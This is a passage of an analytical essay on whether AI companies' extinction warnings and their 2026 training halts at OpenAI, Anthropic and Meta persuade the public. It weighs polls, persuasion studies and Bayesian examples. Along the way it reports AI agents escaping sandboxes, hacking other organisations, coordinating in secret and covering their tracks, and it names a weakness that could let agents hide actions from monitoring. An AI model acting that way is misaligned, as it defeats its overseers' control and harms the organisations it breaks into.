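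None of this shows how quickly the effect wears off when one speaker repeats himself. Knight and Chiang compared newspapers with different records, and Dolnik and colleagues' jurors read about one defendant on one occasion. To measure the decline, researchers would need to have the same audience hear one speaker argue against his interest several times, asking them what they expected before each speech and how much they trusted him after it. They would also need to compare this audience with people who heard only the latest speech. In the example of the general, most of the surprise is gone after the first speech. If real audiences revise their expectations more slowly, a general could surprise the same people several times before they came to see him as a critic.

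## Whether AI companies' warnings still surprise people

Leaders of AI companies have warned for years that their own technology could be catastrophic. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Four days later, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on the leading American companies to cooperate to slow AI development. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it, as Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

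O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls hearing about these fears for months in San Francisco, London and Oxford over a decade ago, when AI had hardly entered everyday life. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, opens with a description of March 2023 that looks like September 2026, in which a new model is behaving deviously online and prominent researchers and executives demand an immediate moratorium. He then reveals the date, which is when Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments".

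Anyone who knows this history should expect more warnings, much as an audience that has twice heard the retired general call for cuts should expect a third call. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* describes warning the public about AI as the basis of Anthropic's brand.

People may still expect one kind of warning but not another. The 2023 statement did not ask anyone to slow down, so a reader who expected Amodei to call AI dangerous might not have expected him to ask his own industry to build it more slowly.

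Many people also don't know the history. On 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years above 10%. The presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god," as Philip Ball recounts in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. The presenter was probably surprised more by the size of the number than by hearing it from Hinton, and only surprise at hearing it from him would count as a disconfirmed position expectation.

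### The argument that warnings sell AI

Some critics think people should expect the warnings because they are good for business. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues that companies valued so highly have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history. If AI can destroy civilization, he jokes, "it can surely handle some work emails". In his view, a warning can be both a real alarm and an advertisement, "intentional or not".

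Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) similarly argues that stories of escaping AI agents bring press coverage and impress potential investors. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both feeds hype and feeds on it. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises Seymour as arguing that companies look more powerful and indispensable the more people describe AI as able to escape control.

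Seymour adds that the danger gives companies a reason to keep building, because they can say that if the careful ones stopped, less careful ones would carry on. A company can therefore present AI both as a threat to everyone and as something it must develop as fast as possible.

In the terms used earlier, *The New Republic* suspects the speakers of reporting bias, while Seymour suspects them of knowledge bias. *The New Republic* finds it hard to trust the motives of anyone in the industry, and thinks companies keep repeating the warnings because they excite investors. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who backed him, speak in good faith, but thinks they are mistaken. He argues that researchers describe regularities in a model's behaviour as its "goals", then slip into treating those goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation.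 He also points out that people in and around the effective altruism movement have swapped estimates of the probability of doom for years. Proof that the speakers are sincere would answer *The New Republic*'s objection but not Seymour's.

The prospect of profit lowers the likelihood ratio of a warning only if it makes companies more likely to warn when there is no danger. An honest doctor's diagnosis is still informative, for example, even though the doctor earns money from treating patients who are ill. Profit could have this effect on companies without anyone planning it. If investors prefer founders who sincerely believe that they are building something world-changing, the best-funded companies will have leaders who believe this, and the public will hear plenty of sincere warnings from them, whether or not the belief is true. Serazio's "intentional or not" is defensible on this reading,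 though he offers no evidence that investors choose founders this way.

The timing of investments is weak evidence for the argument. *The New Republic* observes that AI leaders often issue ominous warnings and then raise enormous sums. But companies that often do both will repeatedly raise money soon after a warning, even if neither affects the other. Comparing companies that warn with similar companies that don't would provide better evidence, as would statements from investors about why they invested.

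### The argument that warnings are bad for business

The newsletter Big Technology disagrees with the critics and argues that the warnings work against the companies' interests. Politicians have responded to the latest warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, while the companies need to grow faster to justify their valuations and are preparing to list their shares. Warnings could therefore hurt revenue and reduce interest in the listings. The newsletter concedes that a frightening product may sound too powerful not to buy, but argues that the possible losses from a slowdown are so large that the warnings would be a "massive failure" as marketing.

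The size of these losses depends on how likely a slowdown is. In September, the federal government was unlikely to impose one soon. Donald Trump favoured fast development, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Opposition to data centres was a more immediate threat. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that neighbours were complaining about the noise and that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the November elections. A company that frightens voters may find it harder to build its next data centre.

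The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in September that Altman had said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because of safety questions. If the report is right, fears about safety can delay a listing, as *Big Technology* suggested. But that wouldn't show that public warnings scared investors away, because a company can postpone a listing over its own safety problems, or give safety as the reason when it has others. On 9 October, a month after Coxon resigned, Serazio still described both companies as eyeing trillion-dollar listings.

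*Big Technology* is also writing mainly about employees who speak out. Its point about pauses applies to chief executives who warn, too, but they can choose when and how to do it, and can ask for a slowdown that also binds their competitors. Even if warnings turn out to hurt business, an executive may have expected them to help it.

Both arguments could be partly right, because a company talks to several audiences at once. The same warning may persuade an investor that the product is powerful and a county official to refuse planning permission for a data centre. The company's real interest depends on how these effects add up, which nobody outside it can judge with much confidence. But the unexpected-position effect depends on what listeners believe that interest to be. A listener convinced by Serazio will discount the next warning, while one convinced by *Big Technology* has more reason to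 attribute it to the facts.

Politico asked Americans a closely related question in a mid-September poll. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about half said AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% said such statements are marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore concludes that the sceptics are a loud minority and that most of the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying".

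The question doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It made people choose between sincerity and marketing, which doesn't fit the views of Serazio, who thinks a warning can be both, or Seymour, who thinks the speakers are sincere but wrong. Seymour could have chosen sincerity and still believed nothing the companies say about extinction, so more than 26% of Americans may discount the warnings. Sincerity also differs from surprise, since people often expect a speaker to say something and still believe he means it.

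### What Americans said in autumn 2026

Four other national polls appeared between mid-September and early October. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are both relevant to trust as well as fear. The table compares all five polls.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Respondents | Main result | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online (±2.2 points) | 63% see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | The Express Tribune |
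| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults (±2.5 points) | Most want AI development slowed, but not stopped | CBS News |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days ending 20 September | 1,277 adults, online (±3 points) | 69% had followed news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown | The Straits Times |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Adults nationwide | 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll |
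| AP-NORC | Reported 8 October | US adults | 64% think AI is developing too fast | Los Angeles Times |

The Reuters/Ipsos result matters most for expectations, because people can't learn to expect warnings they never hear about. By late September, about seven in ten Americans said they had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown, more oversight and stricter safety standards. Those people should find the next such call less surprising, but the figure doesn't measure whether this one surprised them. They may have followed the news because they had never expected a company to ask for such a thing.

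The two questions about human survival measure different things. In the Politico poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it "moderate". None of these terms stands for a fixed probability, so two people who both think the chance is 5% might choose different answers. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could "potentially" threaten human survival, and 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still be very concerned about it, as people are about house fires. So neither poll shows that most Americans think AI will probably kill everyone.

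The poll results largely agree on the speed of development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. In the AP-NORC poll, 27% thought the pace was about right and only 8% thought it was too slow. Public First offered a harder choice, and 48% said AI is now good enough and companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. People who want a slower pace may not have got the idea from the companies, though. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver in the *Los Angeles Times* article, mainly feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he mentioned *Terminator* when he talked about AI harming people.

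### Fearing the technology and distrusting the speaker

Quinnipiac also asked Americans how much they trust the leaders of AI companies, the people who have been issuing the warnings. Only 3% have a lot of trust in them and 21% have some, while 74% have little (29%) or none (45%).

The same people answered both questions, so if 73% are concerned about human survival and 74% distrust the leaders, between 47% (73 + 74 − 100) and 73% are both concerned and distrustful. At least 64% of those concerned about human survival therefore have little or no trust in the leaders who say they share that concern.

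One explanation is that people learned of the danger from sources other than the companies. One was Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company. Another was the news that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems over the summer, which didn't depend on anyone's opinion about the future. Films have also depicted the danger for decades. If this explanation is right, the companies' warnings had little effect, and their leaders' low standing didn't matter.

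Another possibility is that people believe the warnings and distrust the leaders because of them. If a builder told a family that the house he was building for them might collapse, and then went back to work on it, they might believe him and still fire him. "Trust" in a poll can mean confidence in someone's conduct, whereas the trustworthiness ratings in the persuasion experiments mainly measured honesty. Two polls found concern about companies' conduct. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and the people CBS surveyed tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly on their own.

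The polls give this second account some support. About half of Public First's respondents thought the leaders were sincere, but only 24% of Quinnipiac's had some or a lot of trust in them. If the two groups held similar views, at least a quarter of Americans think the leaders mean what they say about extinction but still don't trust them. This is a rough estimate, because the polls were about two weeks apart and used different questions.

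The unexpected-position effect would also produce a gap between fear and trust. In a May poll, CBS News (2026) found that large majorities of Americans thought AI companies wanted more power for themselves. If Americans see these companies as greedy, the companies' warning that AI may kill people could persuade them, just as the criminal's call for stronger courts persuaded his audience. So we would see the pattern in the Quinnipiac poll if the effect were strong, but also if nobody listened to the companies at all.

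Ball suggests that a warning can also persuade because people trust the speaker's expertise. He complains that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best and rarely ask where their estimates come from. An audience that makes the same assumption could be convinced by a warning it fully expected.

### What the polls can't settle

To show that warnings made people afraid, pollsters would at least need to have asked the same question before and after them. The nearest thing to a baseline is a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before the summer's incidents. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The gap between this figure and Politico's 63% doesn't show that fear more than doubled over the summer, because seeing a moderate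 risk of something isn't the same as thinking it likely, and registered voters aren't the same group as all adults.

The June poll shows that fear was already widespread before most of the warnings of 2026, but it had little effect on people's priorities, as only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. People who rank AI so low have probably not kept track of what each company's leaders say about it, so their position expectations may have been weak in June even though company leaders had been giving warnings for years.

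Answers to the two questions that pollsters did repeat changed very little. In September, Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but the rise is within the margin of error for the difference, which is about four points if the August poll had a similar margin to September's. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. Both questions are about the present or everyday life, so fear of extinction could have risen sharply without changing the answers to either. Still, neither result suggests that the September warnings transformed opinion of AI in general.

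Even a clear rise in fear would be hard to explain. People who already worry about AI are more likely to follow news about it, so any link between hearing warnings and feeling afraid could exist because fear leads people to the warnings. The warnings also came in the same weeks as new reports of rogue agents. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Much of the fear in these polls may therefore not be about the loss of control that Amodei and Coxon describe.

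None of these questions measures what people expected the companies to say, which a test of the unexpected-position effect requires. A pollster could use Wood's method and ask people how likely the head of a named company is to call AI a threat to humanity in the next month, and how likely he is to call it safe. The answers might differ a lot between Anthropic and a company with no record of such warnings. They would also help show whether an audience's views have stopped shifting because people already believe the warnings or because they have learned to discount them.

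### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Coxon's resignation is a useful test because it drew a new response to an old claim. He was 27 and, in Ball's description, a junior researcher, and he had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic. He wrote in posts on X that both companies were racing towards an AI that could improve itself, and that the people building it earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, confirmed that he and others believed this, and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. O'Connell says that Amodei also agreed publicly, and credits the resignation with a wave of headlines in papers such as the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times*.

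Ball finds this odd because nothing in the warning was new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at length in 2014, Stephen Hawking repeated it, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. If repetition had made everyone stop reacting to the warning, Coxon's version should have gone unnoticed.

Perhaps he got attention because he was a new kind of speaker. He had given up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world, which looks like a sacrifice. Readers who expected Anthropic to warn about AI may also have been surprised when one of its own researchers accused it of being reckless, since it is the company best known for its caution.

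This explanation has problems. Hinton, who had much greater standing, had already left a large company to speak about the same danger. *Big Technology* also points out that critics of AI companies can look forward to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, so a reader may not see much of a sacrifice, though the newsletter adds that this doesn't make the warnings wrong. *The New Republic* thought it a curious time to resign and talk up the power of the technology, since Anthropic was planning a share listing that could value it at two trillion dollars. Hubinger kept his job, and Seymour describes Hubinger's statement as officially sanctioned, so a reader who agrees with Seymour won't credit Hubinger with any sacrifice.

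Unlike earlier outsiders who argued that AI is dangerous, Coxon had worked at two AI companies and could say whether the people there meant their warnings. He told readers that his former colleagues' fear was real. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, answering the sales-pitch argument before anyone could apply it to him. Readers who believed him had reason to give more weight to the warnings executives had issued since 2023. A week later, Public First found that about half of Americans thought the leaders were sincere, but without an earlier figure we can't tell whether Coxon had changed any minds. His testimony could also only remove a suspicion of reporting bias. Seymour read the same posts, accepted that Coxon meant them, and was no more worried than before.

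The other explanation is that the summer's incidents had changed the audience. By the time Coxon posted, his readers had spent weeks hearing about AI systems out of control. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts the incidents first and turns to Coxon near the end. In late July, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own agents. In late August, a 91-page report by independent researchers described about 1,200 agents planning the Hugging Face attack together on secret message boards and trying to cover it up afterwards. News of further break-ins followed in September.

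Under Bayes' rule, this could make an old warning more effective without making the speaker more credible. In a hypothetical example, a listener who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe should move to about 10% after hearing a warning with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the news has already raised her estimate to 20%, the same warning should take her to 33%. Her estimate now rises nearly three times as much, although she trusts the speaker no more than before. The incidents also gave careful readers something to check, unlike a bare statement of fear.

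Seymour disputes what the incidents showed. According to *Internazionale*'s summary of his argument, OpenAI had given its models tools for acting online and relaxed the safety restrictions to test them, so the programs did what people had set them up to do. A reader who accepts this has less reason to raise her estimate. But the explanation depends only on many people having raised theirs, whether or not they should have.

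Neither explanation fully fits the timing. The wave of articles about extinction came after 8 September. If the incidents alone had caused it, it should have come with the first disclosures in July or the long report in August. If the speaker alone had caused it, Hinton's resignation or the book by Soares and Yudkowsky should have set off a similar wave earlier. Ball suggests that Coxon's posts were a "final straw" amid growing unease, which fits the dates better. The incidents probably made people ready to listen, and a resignation with a quotable accusation gave journalists a reason to write about the danger that week. Hubinger's confirmation and Amodei's essay then kept the story going.

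That explains attention, but editors value surprise for its own sake, and a story can be widely covered without persuading many people. Petty and colleagues found that readers were surprised by the writer who argued against his own group but did not trust him more for it. The same may be true of many people who read about Coxon.

### Changing only the speaker

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the speaker and the background separately. Everyone would read the same warning, attributed to the head of an AI company, a researcher who had just resigned from one, or a university scientist with no stake in the industry. Half of each group would first read a plain account of the July break-in, and the other half would first read something unrelated. If the speaker matters most, the researcher who resigned should be more persuasive than the executive in both halves. If the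 incidents matter most, all three speakers should be more persuasive after the account of the break-in, and by about the same amount. Using a fictional company would help, since many people have already heard about the real ones.

The design would also need versions in which each speaker says AI is safe, so that researchers could rule out the possibility that one argument is simply better, as the prosecutor helped to do in the 1966 experiment. After years of warnings, reassurance may now be the position people least expect from a company like Anthropic. People who think slowdowns hurt sales will see an obvious motive for reassurance and discount it. But people who really believe companies warn in order to sell should find a chief executive more believable when he calls his newest model ordinary and harmless, because he appears to be talking down his own product. If the people who call the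 warnings marketing don't find him more believable, they probably distrust whatever the company says, largely regardless of whether it serves the company's interest.

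## What the public knows about a company's interest in halting

By September 2026, people who followed AI news knew that executives at the leading companies warned of catastrophe while their companies kept training more powerful models. Another warning would not surprise these people, but a halt would, because a company that has warned for years without stopping doesn't seem likely to stop now.

A halt is also harder to dismiss as salesmanship, because a company can't sell a model it holds back. The company may still gain from a halt in other ways, and most people know little about those.

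### A costly halt and a convenient one

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 24% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. She has heard one company's warnings many times, so this figure already includes whatever she learned from them. The company then halts training of its newest model. To apply Bayes' rule again, she has to estimate how likely a company that had given all those warnings would be to halt if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. (These figures and the others in this example are invented.)

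If she thinks halting would cost the company a lot, she might put the chances at 0.30 and 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 15, and her estimate rises from 24% to 83%. If she thinks halting would help the company, she might put them at 0.30 and 0.15. The ratio is 2, and her estimate rises only to 39%.

The halt would surprise her in both cases, because beforehand she would have given it a 9% chance if she thought it costly and a 19% chance if she thought it useful.

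Many people can't tell whether a halt hurts or helps the company. A listener who considers both equally likely should average the two values for a needless halt. With that average, 0.085, her estimate rises to 53%. Because a company that gains by halting is more likely to halt, she should also raise her probability that this company gains from 50% to 68%.

### What a halt costs and what it may bring

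| Effect on the company | How it comes about | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Loses revenue | A model reaches customers late or never | Whether an announced release date passes, but not what the model would have earned |
| Loses its lead | Competitors keep training | What competitors release, but not how good the company's unreleased models are |
| Loses investors | Investors offer less money or wait | The share price of a listed company, but only scattered reports about a private one |
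| Gains favourable rules | Officials let it police itself, or impose rules on everyone that it already meets | The rules, but not whether the company halted to get them |
| Gains reputation | Customers and voters think it responsible | Polls taken before and after the halt |
| Gains legal cover | It can tell a court that it acted once it knew of a problem | Court filings, often years later |
| Saves computing | It can use its chips for customers or other research | Very little |

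Outsiders can often confirm that a company missed a release date, but they can't check what would have happened without the halt. If a model was too unreliable or too expensive to sell, the company would have delayed it anyway. It loses nothing by calling the delay a safety measure, and the public may credit it with a sacrifice it didn't make.

The executives who decide on a halt also have their own interests. In a review of research on product recalls, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) note that managers may suppress voluntary recalls because they fear looking incompetent and damaging their job prospects. AI executives may have the same fear. But as with the dam manager's fear for his job, this fear makes a halt better evidence only if the fear prevents a larger share of needless halts than of necessary ones.

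### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI's first halt of 2026 followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, for two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

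The visible loss to OpenAI was a delay of a few weeks, and outsiders had only the company's word for its length. OpenAI may have halted because its staff thought the models were dangerous, but it also had other reasons. The break-in was already public, so carrying on as before would have looked reckless. There was also an ordinary engineering reason to stop, because a model that can leave its test environment to look for answers may learn to cheat instead of learning the task.

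Reports differ on what triggered the second pause, in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to the agents' probing and calls it the second pause in three months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a research model that exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Readers of the first account might suspect OpenAI was trying to placate governments, while readers of the second are more likely to think it was repairing a fault.

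Outsiders also learned about this pause late. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause must therefore have started around 20 September, but OpenAI didn't announce it until 25 September. It didn't announce the resumption until 23 October, so for three weeks after training resumed, someone following the news could have believed that OpenAI was still making a sacrifice by pausing.

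The pause also left much of OpenAI's business unaffected. It stopped training and internal use of the company's most capable models, but Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a new model four days after announcing the pause. If this small French site is right, a customer might have seen no sign of the pause.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's maintainers released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw, which outsiders could check. This makes it more believable that OpenAI used the time for security work, though it doesn't show what the pause cost.

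Outsiders have less evidence about the repairs to OpenAI's own systems. The Straits Times reports that a pilot review by two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

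OpenAI's third halt concerned a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's own tests.

Of the three halts, this one looks most like a sacrifice. OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell, and did so because of its own tests, not because an outsider had caught the model misbehaving. The news also came from *The Wall Street Journal*, and people are less suspicious of statements they seem to overhear, though a company can leak a story on purpose.

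OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the model may have been a poor product. Another break-in could also have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and made a share listing harder. These reasons don't make the model any safer, but they would apply even if it posed no danger to humanity.

A halt of this kind is mainly evidence about one company's models and controls. A listener could reasonably become almost certain that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions but raise her estimate of the probability of human extinction by only a percentage point or two.

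### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's halt was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, the company said it had stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations, which presumably prompted the halt.

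Anthropic appeared to give up little, since it paused some of its environments and not all training. Outsiders can't tell how much those environments mattered to its next model, or whether it moved the computing power to other environments. It also had good reason to stop the evaluations even if it saw no wider danger, because another break-in could have harmed a fourth organisation.

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the company's delay of its Muse model while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down. The disadvantage to Meta that outsiders could see was a later launch. Meta may have found a real security problem, or the model may have needed more work for other reasons.

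Zuckerberg also used the delay to argue that if a company can stop on its own when it finds a problem, governments have less reason to make everyone stop. A listener who notices that this argument helps Meta oppose rules it wouldn't like may discount the delay. His view that a general slowdown is unnecessary is also what most people would expect from the head of a company building AI, so it isn't made more persuasive by being unexpected. He could still be right about both points.

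Altman and Amodei faced suspicion of self-interest because both had supported a slowdown across the industry. A company loses ground to competitors if it halts alone, but it may keep its lead if it persuades everyone to halt. A listener could therefore see a company's own halt as a sacrifice but still suspect that its call for a general halt serves its interests.

### When the failure is already public

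Most of these halts came after the public knew something had gone wrong. People partly expect such a halt, because critics, customers and lawyers will demand a response whether or not the failure points to a larger danger.

Suppose news of a break-in has raised a listener's estimate of catastrophe from 24% to 40%. She thinks a company in this position would have a 70% chance of halting if the danger were real and a 50% chance if it were not, so she puts the overall chance of a halt at 58%. When the company halts, the likelihood ratio is only 1.4, and her estimate rises from 40% to 48%, half as much as it rose after the news of the break-in.

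A second halt after a second failure should surprise an observer even less than the first, but it may still be informative. OpenAI had strengthened its controls over the summer, and a model still got onto the internet in September. The second failure is evidence that the controls were hard to get right, which nobody could have learned from the August pause alone.

A company can avoid this problem by halting before outsiders know of any failure, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But its agents' earlier break-ins were already well known. People who had followed them may have expected OpenAI to be careful with its next model, or suspected that it was acting before somebody else exposed the failure, like the defendant who volunteers that he had been drinking.

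### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's August pause came six months after it weakened its commitment to halt. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more powerful, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that a new version dropped the pledge in February. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

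People who knew about the change had reason to think a later halt less likely. Whether they should also have found such a halt more convincing depends on which halts they thought had become rarer. Suppose that under the old pledge a listener put the chance of a halt at 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.04 if it were not. If the new policy halves both figures, a halt becomes more surprising, but the ratio is still 15, so a halt still raises her probability that the danger is real from 24% to 83%. If she instead concludes that Anthropic now halts when it is convenient, she might put the two chances at 0.3 and 0.1. A halt would then raise her probability only to 49%, even though it would be slightly more surprising than under the pledge.

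The new condition gives her some reason to choose the second pair of figures. If Anthropic follows its policy and pauses only when it has a significant lead, a pause suggests that it has one and can stop without falling behind. She should then see less of a sacrifice than if the company had promised to stop regardless of what its competitors did. She may also doubt that a halt will last, as voters doubted that a candidate who had changed sides on taxes would act on his new position.

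Dropping the pledge therefore probably made a halt more surprising and less trusted among people who follow such policies closely. Anthropic's August pause can't confirm this, because it covered only part of the company's work and followed a public failure, so people might have expected it with or without the pledge.

Most Americans had probably never heard of the pledge, so its removal can't have changed what they expected. Anthropic's reputation for caution also hadn't made its leader, Amodei, especially trusted. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports that 75% of Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust him to act responsibly on AI, compared with about 70% for Altman and Zuckerberg.

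### Admitting the motive

A company that gains from a halt could say so. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier tested this kind of candour in *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003), using companies that did good works. According to Coppock's *Coming Clean* (2003), 160 students read about unnamed companies selling baby food, software, sports clothing or health insurance. One software company paid its employees to teach people to use computers. In one version, the company said only that it hoped to relieve a social problem, and in another it added that it hoped to expand the market for its software. The students said why they thought the company had started the programme and rated the company on qualities such as sincerity.

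When the benefit to the company was obvious, students thought worse of companies that mentioned only the public good. Admitting the benefit did not seem to hurt a company's ratings. But students who hadn't noticed the benefit themselves thought worse of companies that pointed it out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception* quotes Grier as saying that "the perception of deception" makes consumers sceptical, rather than the tactic itself.

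Many Americans already suspect AI companies of wanting power, so a company that claims to be halting only for humanity's sake may be less persuasive than one that admits it also wants to avoid lawsuits. But the admission could make the company less persuasive to an audience that hasn't thought about lawsuits.

However, the students were judging companies, not whether a danger was real, and the two judgements can move in opposite directions. Suppose the listener at 24% thinks a halt might help the company. If the company admits that it would, she may think it more honest. But she can no longer treat the halt as a sacrifice, so it should persuade her less, leaving her at 39% instead of 53%.

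### What investors know

Investors usually know more than voters about what a halt would cost a company. Large investors in a private company can often see its revenue and plans, and they can ask what a delayed model would have earned. They also have reason to find out, because their own money is at stake.

Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, studied how investors react when companies recall unsafe products. For recalls overseen by the American consumer safety regulator between 1996 and 2007, they compared each company's share price around the announcement with the price expected from the wider market's movement. Companies that recalled products proactively lost more value than those that were slower to act, whatever the type of company or product.

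The researchers suggest that investors took a prompt recall as a sign that the problem was too serious for the company to wait. This resembles the reasoning behind augmentation. A recall is expensive, so investors conclude that the facts must have forced the company into it. They believe the company about the danger, so they pay less for its shares.

Other findings are less consistent. In China, investors reacted worse to passive recalls than to proactive ones. The period studied also matters. Chen and colleagues measured the immediate reaction, while Yan Liu and Venkatesh Shankar found that starting a recall voluntarily reduced its long-term cost to shareholders (described in Texas A&M, 2017). Investors may at first treat a voluntary recall as bad news and later value the company's willingness to act.

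If investors in AI companies reason in the same way, a halt could persuade them that a model has a serious problem and make them less willing to fund the company that built it. They might react differently if they already worry about safety. In a summer survey, Just Capital (2026) found that safety and security was the top concern about AI among investors, corporate leaders and the public alike, well above American competitiveness.

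The public could learn something about a company's interest in halting from how investors react, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price when they halted. Meta did, so researchers could measure how its price moved when news of the Muse delay broke. A fall could reflect lost sales, new fears about the model or both, though.

### What officials know

Officials can find out things that investors and voters cannot, because they can summon executives and demand documents, and some of them run systems that AI agents have broken into. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An official whose agency was among them would have had direct evidence of the problem and relied less on OpenAI's reasons for halting.

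Officials without such evidence may rely on what the companies say. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed a pause in September. She argued that if the people developing the technology were clear about it, officials should be too. Warnings from people with a stake in the matter persuaded her, or at least gave her a useful argument.

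Officials' own interests also affect how they respond. The European Union has almost no companies building the most advanced models, so a pause would hurt it less than it would hurt the United States. But its officials had spent the past year trying to catch up, which makes von der Leyen's position less convenient than it looks. Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought China would gain from it. An official who believes that a halt would hurt a company may still oppose it, because that harm may be what he objects to.

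### What voters know

Voters mostly have to judge a halt from the news, and pollsters have rarely asked what they think of one. Politico asked people why they think AI leaders give warnings, and Reuters/Ipsos asked whether a slowdown would be good. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) measured how trustworthy people find these leaders. None of these questions covers why people think OpenAI paused or whether they think it lost money by doing so.

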